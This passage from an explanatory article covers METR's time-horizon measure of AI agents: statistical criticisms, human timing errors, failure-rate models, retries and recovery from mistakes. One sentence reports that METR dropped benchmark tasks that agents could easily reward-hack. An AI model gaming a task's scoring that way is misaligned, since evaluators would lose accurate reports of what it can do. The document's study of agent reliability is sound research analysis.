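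Part of the gap may come from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. This is easier to do for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately, than for choosing a research direction, where results may take months and people may disagree about what counts as success.

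There are too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate that could be compared with the 3.6-month doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Both examples are also quite different from repairing a reproducible bug, which gives quick feedback. Repairs need more judgment when the bug report is vague, when several fixes would work but some would suit the project better, or when the damage from a bad fix would appear only months later.

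### What a long horizon means for a one-hour repair

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its success falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did. A one-hour task is 5.32 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula predicts a success rate of

σ(0.565 × 5.32) = 95%.

Such an agent would still fail one in 20 one-hour tasks. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as in the original paper, its 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours. The slope could differ for newer models, and a steeper curve would mean fewer failures on one-hour tasks.

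The prediction also depends on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a small set of real tasks from METR's own code, and compared the maintainers' times with those of contractors who did not know the project. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

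A repair that takes a maintainer one hour may therefore count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. This would lower the predicted success rate from 66% to between 16% and 35% for GPT-5, and from 95% to between 66% and 84% for the agent with a 40-hour horizon. The jobs came from a single organisation, so the range may not hold for other projects, but it shows that an agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on some repairs that an experienced maintainer would call short.

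Newer models' results on the long issues in SWE-bench Verified are at least as good as these predictions, though memorised answers may have helped.

### Why some short tasks still fail

How long tasks take humans predicts an agent's average success much better than its success on any one task. Across all the models in the original paper, differences in human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, but tasks with the same human time varied widely in difficulty for the models.

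METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% horizon is an average over these groups, so it doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on each task.

This limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose an agent always solves ten of 30 such tasks, always fails another ten, and has an even chance on each of the rest, for an average success rate of 50%. With three attempts at every task, it would solve an average of 18.75 tasks, or about 63%. If it had an even chance on all 30, its average success rate would be the same, but three attempts would solve 87.5% on average. Rerunning an agent therefore helps much less than one would expect from its average success rate, because it fails some tasks every time.

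An agent can fail a short task because it doesn't look for the information it needs. Suppose a program crashes only on one customer's computer. A support engineer might ask the customer for a log file, find an outdated driver and finish within half an hour. An agent that only searches the source code could fail no matter how long it runs. Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information or got no clear feedback on their work.

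The fitted curve also does not show the abrupt drop in success between single-step tasks that take under a minute and HCAST tasks that take over a minute. The single-step tasks mostly test whether a model can make one correct choice, while the HCAST tasks require it to use tools and respond to what it finds. An agent can know everything needed for a five-minute repair and still run the wrong command or stop before checking the result.

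Some failures result from flaws in the benchmark. METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to reward-hack.

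## Statistical checks and criticisms of time horizons

Reanalyses of METR's data largely confirm how fast time horizons have grown, but a single model's horizon can be off by a factor of two or more. The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them and has timed people on only a handful of those. Critics also say that METR's tasks are tidier than everyday software work, so even an accurate horizon is hard to apply to a real repair. Task lengths in this section are again the times people take to complete the tasks.

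### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate an agent's time horizon accurately only if the agent fails plenty of the test tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of long tasks, which at first made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR reports that the number of long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five.

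A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed so many of the long tasks that the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Rein's comment on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR calculates its intervals by refitting the curve to random resamples of the results. If a resample leaves out most of the few tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, there is little data on the task length at which it starts to fail, and the estimate rises sharply.

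shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. With so few tasks, progress in one narrow skill can lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. shash42 doubted that the gains would carry over to other work, but didn't accuse the companies of training specifically to do well on METR's chart.

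Opus 4.6 illustrates this sensitivity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its lead over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the agent has to improve a measurable result. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no memorised answers. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is mostly in optimisation, which is a different skill from finding a fault.

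By June 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the limits of the best models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, although it occasionally misread detailed instructions.

The task set that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 again includes tasks that strong agents fail, but it doesn't solve the shortage of measurements of how long humans take. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

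### The shape of the curve

METR's fit is meant to choose the horizon *h* and slope *β* that make the agent's results most probable. Until the correction of March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty that grew with *β*², which favoured shallow curves. Most tasks are much shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so they determine the upper end of its curve. From there, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

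Failures on easy tasks still distort the estimates in the same direction. The fit penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the penalty is ln(1/0.001) = 6.9, compared with ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 at a predicted 90%. A few careless failures on one-minute tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. To test this, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This imaginary agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

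Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One assumed that an agent fails at least one run in 200 however easy the task is, another gave all agents the same slope, and several assumed no particular shape for the curve. Reasonable alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted each agent's success on it from the other results. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, which suggests that the data are too noisy to give each agent its own slope. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that many different curves produce the exponential trend, so the trend doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

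The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very hard tasks make the curve shallower and can lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent hasn't become worse at anything. METR acknowledged this in January 2026 and called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". It said a more flexible curve would be better, but it had wanted a method that was easy to understand. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Maintainers therefore can't use METR's chart to find out which repairs an agent almost never gets wrong.

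### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats the time each task takes a human as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Under the same assumptions, the average of three successful attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

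Random errors in task-length estimates don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose METR's experts estimate the lengths of 20 tasks that each take four hours, and their estimates range from one hour to 16. Agents will pass the tasks labelled 16 hours as often as the other four-hour tasks, so their time horizon will seem longer than it is.

To judge the size of this effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to times without error. This brought Opus 4.6's horizon down to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is imprecise, and Barry can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. In a simpler test, Barry lowered every human time above eight hours to eight. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few extreme overestimates of human time can't be the main reason those horizons are long.

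| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Every change in the table shortens the horizon, though even the lowest figure is just inside METR's interval. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts instead raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Combined with the adjustment for random error, this would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's figure. This estimate is rough because the two adjustments may overlap.

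An error shared by all the people METR timed would matter more. ErnestScribbler calculates that if they were all too slow or too fast by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a measured 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 or 28 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's human completion times are certainly too long. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and obtained about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest, but Witkin considers the speed bonus too uncertain to offset the incentive to work slowly.

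The incentive to work slowly depends on a person's chance of being fastest. Suppose the rate is $100 an hour and people take four hours on average. The fastest person gets a bonus of $400, the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. Working an hour longer earns $100, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. People with a good chance of winning therefore earn more by hurrying, while those with little chance earn more by working slowly. Hourly pay may well have inflated some completion times, but probably not all of them.

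METR agrees that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work, since its own maintainers were much faster. Witkin concludes that researchers should abandon the chart, but the times can still show how long a newcomer to the code takes, as long as they aren't applied to maintainers.

Witkin also expected METR's intervals to show enormous uncertainty if they accounted for how few people METR had timed. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals widened by only 14%. However, that calculation can't correct for any bias in the choice of people.

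### Why the growth rate is more reliable

An error that affects all human times equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every time is too long by a factor *c*, so is every horizon, and METR's trend line becomes

log₂(*c* × *h*) = log₂ *c* + *a* + *b* × *d*

The line moves up, but its slope *b*, which sets the doubling time, stays the same.

Witkin replies that the errors vary with task length. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors, but nobody can do the short ones much faster. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks have the right times, its eight-hour tasks really take four hours, and the error grows steadily in between. The logarithm of the recorded time, in minutes, is then 1.13 times the logarithm of the true time, so true horizons take 1.13 times as long to double as recorded ones. The doubling time since 2023 would be 148 days instead of 131. Witkin's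 argument is sound, but even a twofold error on the longest tasks lengthens the doubling time only modestly.

Other errors would make growth look too slow. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates short times more than long ones, so without it the early models' horizons would be shorter and growth since then faster. The times recorded for long tasks may also be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR and considers it the one bias that could change the doubling time. In every other test, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

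A different definition of the horizon changes the growth rate much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an agent is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the people METR timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so their success rate is a poor measure of human reliability.

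In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four reasonable statistical models described METR's past data almost equally well but made very different predictions about future growth. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fits the AI models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does, and because METR sees no sign of slowing. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to level off, so this evidence can't rule out a later slowdown.

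### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

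where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the agent's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined together, which can rise steeply in one place and gently in another. They required only that it never fall.

Nguyen and Fithian's more detailed version uses item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students and exam questions. Like the Rasch model of the DeepSWE results, it estimates agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. It allows a task to be harder or easier than its human completion time suggests, and tasks in the same family to share part of that difference. It also allows for repeated runs giving similar results. If runs were independent, an agent would get the same result in every run on about 60% of tasks.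 The actual figure was 83%, which is another reason not to expect much from rerunning an agent.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For example, an agent that passes 52% of three-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of about nine minutes. A new agent that does three percentage points better at every length has a horizon of over 30 minutes, more than three times as long, though it is hardly more capable. The time people spend reading instructions may partly explain the flat stretch, since it adds minutes to a task without making it harder for an agent.

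Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both curves had better average scores than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the line and both curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch makes little difference to predictions of how today's agents handle one-hour repairs.

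When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities instead of their horizons, suitably rescaled, the points almost exactly matched METR's. METR's chart can therefore still show that ability has risen steadily, even if the minutes it gives for some models are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

### Tidy tasks

Better statistics can't correct for unrealistic tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways most of their tasks differ from ordinary work. In these tasks, a program can score the result, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, a single mistake rarely ruins everything, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. A real repair to a payment system could meet none of these conditions. The agent might have to ask another team which behaviour is correct, share a test server, and avoid charging customers by mistake while colleagues keep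 editing the same code.

Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The figure covers only models released up to early 2025, and a plain pass rate doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. When METR compared tasks of equal length, it found that models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved similarly on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that tidy tasks overstate the length of everyday work that models can handle, but not how fast that length is growing.

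METR concedes that its tasks are "much cleaner" than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an employee's job. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an even wider gap, with 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data.

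A reader who replied to Witkin's article argued that critics should predict how far the trend will extend to other work rather than simply reject it. The reader recalled that some sceptics had expected no exponential growth outside software, but METR later found similar trends, with different horizons, in several other fields. The method doesn't work for every kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether models could answer questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and model success across a wide range of job tasks.

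Witkin also suspects models have seen some of the answers. Of 35 HCAST task families that Witkin confirmed were in the original set, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks suggests such exposure has little effect for most models. But Barry counts only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public, so some of the tasks Barry treats as private may be ones Witkin would exclude.

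### Longer tasks and other benchmarks

Human time may become a less useful measure as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, while a month-long project divides fairly easily into parts. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might complete much larger projects by dividing them up, so going from 80 hours to 800 could be easier than going from 8 to 80. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

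Nguyen and Fithian similarly point out that difficulty rises fairly evenly with the time a task takes humans, from half an hour up to METR's longest tasks of about 30 hours, but that the trend could flatten or steepen beyond that. A straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

These patterns are hard to check on other benchmarks because METR's approach requires a new study of human times for each one. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating a task's difficulty from models' results and converting that into human time, which could put repair benchmarks on METR's scale without hiring anyone. But the conversion assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, so it can't independently test that assumption. It would also work badly for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, because in METR's data these are all about equally hard for models.

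## Mathematical models of why longer tasks fail more often

A time horizon measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. Longer tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps that can go wrong. But this doesn't explain why an agent passes some tasks every time and fails others of the same length every time. Many failures seem to come from particular obstacles, so rerunning an agent on a hard repair often achieves little. Task lengths in this section are the times humans take, except where they are counted in steps.

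### Independent steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing the task is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A four-hour repair contains eight half-hours. For the agent to have a 50% chance of completing it, *p* must be the eighth root of 0.5, or about 92%. An agent that gets 11 of every 12 half-hours right will therefore fail about half of its four-hour repairs.

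By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step can double the number of steps an agent is likely to complete. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that scores on short tests can seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

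### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data without choosing a step size. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. If a long task is just shorter ones joined end to end, and failing any part fails the whole, then

*S*(*a* + *b*) = *S*(*a*) × *S*(*b*)

A steadily falling success rate can satisfy this rule only if it is exponential:

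*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. It works like a half-life, because each further *h* minutes of work halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR estimated 25 minutes. The formula's predictions for other task lengths also differ from those of METR's logistic curve.

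| Task length | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

According to METR's curve, GPT-5 fails more short tasks and passes more long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. Other AI models show the same pattern. The half-life model predicts that the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times as long.

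Part of the mismatch may come from METR's fitting method, which at the time included a penalty that favoured shallow curves. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the results on METR's original tasks and found a steeper slope for GPT-5, equivalent to 0.77 per doubling instead of 0.57. (This is not the Zhao who led *Failure as a Process*.) If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes, the steeper slope gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, close to Ord's 44, and a predicted success rate of 20% at eight hours, still more than twice what the half-life model predicts. The mismatch on long tasks is therefore better evidence against a single constant failure rate than the mismatch on short ones.

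### A failure rate that seems to fall

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* adopts a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The Weibull model is the same as the half-life model when *k* is 1, and when *k* is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. A reanalysis of METR's data estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a *k* of 0.67 and a success rate of 20% on eight-hour tasks. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord points out that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

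A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent seem to become more reliable as a task goes on, even if its failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 12 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 48% on two-hour tasks and 31% on eight-hour tasks, while a single half-life of two hours would give 50% and 6%. The average falls more slowly because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at two hours, so the further decline comes mostly from the easy tasks, where success drops slowly.

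Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked out when it applies. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the whole logistic curve. GPT-5's published horizons meet this condition, with a ratio of 18%. Zhao's steeper slope gives a ratio of 29%, which is too high for such a mixture and, in Zhao's framework, implies that the failure rate rises during a task. Neither estimate shows that an agent's failure rate falls as it works.

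The same caution applies to comparisons with people. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also noted that averaging over people of different ability would have the same effect.

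### Always, never and sometimes

Repeated runs of the same task test more directly whether failures are random. About a third of METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon were solved on every run, about a third on none, and the rest on some, so about two thirds had the same result every time. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only 3% of tasks. With the half-life model's success rates for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, that share would be at most 7%.

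The most likely explanation is that some tasks contain an obstacle that stops this agent every time. The agent may not know how an old library behaves, or it may misread the same ambiguous sentence on every attempt. A faulty hidden test would have the same effect. Suppose each half-hour of work has a one-in-12 chance of containing such an obstacle, and the agent makes no other mistakes. About half of all four-hour tasks then contain no obstacle. The agent always passes those and always fails the rest, so its average success rate is about 50%, the same as if it made random mistakes at the same rate. The independent-steps formula can therefore predict the average correctly even when the outcome on each task is fixed in advance.

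GPT-5 was run only a handful of times on each task it "always" passed. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass it six times in a row 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may still have a small chance of failing some of these tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's count of identical results shows the same pattern across many AI models. Another test measures the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. If each task had its own constant failure rate, four runs would be as risky as one run of a task four times as long, so this horizon would be four times shorter than the ordinary one for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than they would with constant failure rates, even if those rates differed from task to task.

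Luck still matters in the third with mixed results. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs by the same model on the same task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. For each task, it scores from 0 to 1 how closely a run's tools matched those used in most of the successful runs. On tasks with mixed results, successful runs averaged 0.644 and failed runs 0.585. The study concludes that random departures from the usual approach decide whether a capable agent succeeds. However, successful runs are likely to match the usual approach better because they define it. Each model also had only three runs per task.

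### Retrying a hard repair

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the agent faces an obstacle it can't overcome. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of repairs, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. Its first attempt at an unfamiliar repair has a 50% chance of success. If that fails, the second attempt has a 1 in 6 chance. After further failures, the chance falls to 1 in 10 on the third attempt and 1 in 18 on the fourth. If errors were purely random, it would stay at 50%.

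Real tasks don't fall into three neat groups, so *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lets success rates vary continuously between 0 and 1, following what statisticians call a beta distribution. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)

The average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and small values of *a* and *b* mean that most tasks have rates near 0 or 1. Setting both to 0.25 gives the same average and spread as the three groups. With these values, the agent would leave 38% of repairs unsolved after three attempts and 28% after ten. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would leave only 0.1% unsolved after ten.

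After two or three failures, it therefore makes more sense to change something than to run the same agent again. A maintainer could supply a log file, clarify the issue, try a different model or take over the diagnosis. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell a correct patch from the wrong ones.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The independent-steps formula assumes that no step affects the chance of getting the next one right. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

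Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

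Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

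Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered without reasoning managed at most six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Assuming any single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions.

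Current coding agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning of this kind is probably weak in them. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, and these descriptions can't show the cause.

A coding agent's mistakes also remain in the files it has edited, regardless of what the conversation contains. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue from there. The score was the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

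A truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the score fell from 50% to 44%. A clean history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment because the task existed only in the conversation, but here it hid a mistake that still needed correcting.

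The result doesn't show whether newer models still self-condition, because Pakhomov and colleagues didn't vary the number of past errors. The two edits also differed in ways other than truthfulness, and 71% of the runs used all 24 allowed steps, so the limit may have affected the scores. Even so, the experiment suggests that a harness that shortens an agent's history should keep a record of failed fixes.

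### Longer tasks can be harder from the start

The half-life model also assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are no harder than a four-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the AI model multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. A 48-step task began with the same 24 steps as its 24-step counterpart.

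Qwen3-8B, a small model with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although they added only 144 tokens. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps, and the longer lists caused about half of that drop. When Qwen3-8B did steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about that of the short task.

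Both models are small, and arithmetic is very different from debugging. But a large repair may also give an agent a longer issue and more code from the start. The experiment also weakens conclusions about how failure rates change during METR's tasks. In Zhao's main analysis, results for nine of the ten strongest models on the newer task set suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, but that interpretation depends on the assumption that failed in the experiment. The suggested rise also disappeared for all ten models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

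### Recovery from mistakes

Recovery works in the opposite direction. If an agent makes a mistake in a step with probability *e* and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do harm, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

In the four-hour example, *e* is one in 12 per half-hour. Without recovery, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Repairing half of its mistakes raises this to 71%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 94%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can therefore complete much longer tasks without making fewer of them. In Zhao and colleagues' logs, most successful runs contained at least one error, which shows that agents recover in practice.

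Recovering from only some of its errors may not help an agent complete a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. This fits the assumption that one uncorrected mistake can ruin a task, although the runs with full recovery may have involved easier tasks. Agents also recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as an earlier one, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type, so an earlier mistake can apparently help an agent as well as mislead it.

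Recovery is much harder when nothing reveals the mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers office-style computer work that takes more than 60 steps and involves several applications. Mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the last step. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took over runs that had already gone wrong, they recovered 21.7% and 23.7% of those runs, respectively. In software repair, an agent can often detect mistakes earlier by running tests after each edit, so recovery rates may well be higher.

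### Comparing long tasks with matched short ones

Success can fall with task length because longer tasks give more chances for mistakes, because they contain harder steps, or because earlier work makes later steps harder. Peng and colleagues argued in July 2026 that only the third is a weakness specific to long tasks, and that a falling success curve doesn't prove an agent has it. An agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) even without this weakness. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the 80% rate doesn't fully explain the failures.

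Their proposed test divides a long task into stages with clear pass conditions. Researchers first run the agent on each stage separately, starting from correct code, with the same model, harness and tools as in the full task. If *q*₁ is its success rate on the first stage, *q*₂ on the second, and so on, the expected success rate on the whole task is

*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

They then run the agent on the whole task and calculate what Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual:

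*Γ* = ln(*P*(expected) / *P*(observed))

In the example, *Γ* is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual near zero means the short stages fully predict the result. A negative residual means the agent does better on the whole task than expected, perhaps because it recovers from mistakes or learns from feedback.

Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 development stages. Agents score about 80% or more when they start each stage from correct code, but at best 38% when they keep building on their own work. Ordinary accumulation of mistakes could explain much of this gap. If agents had an independent 80% chance of completing each stage, they would complete a stage and the three earlier ones it depends on only 41% of the time.

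ChainSWE's results allow a rough version of the test. Agents fully solved 20.0% of chains when each repair started from correct code and 17.0% when it started from their own earlier repairs. The residual, ln(20.0/17.0) = 0.16, is small, so most of the difficulty of completing a chain comes from having to get about three repairs right. Success on individual issues fell much more because it also counts repairs attempted after an earlier one had failed.

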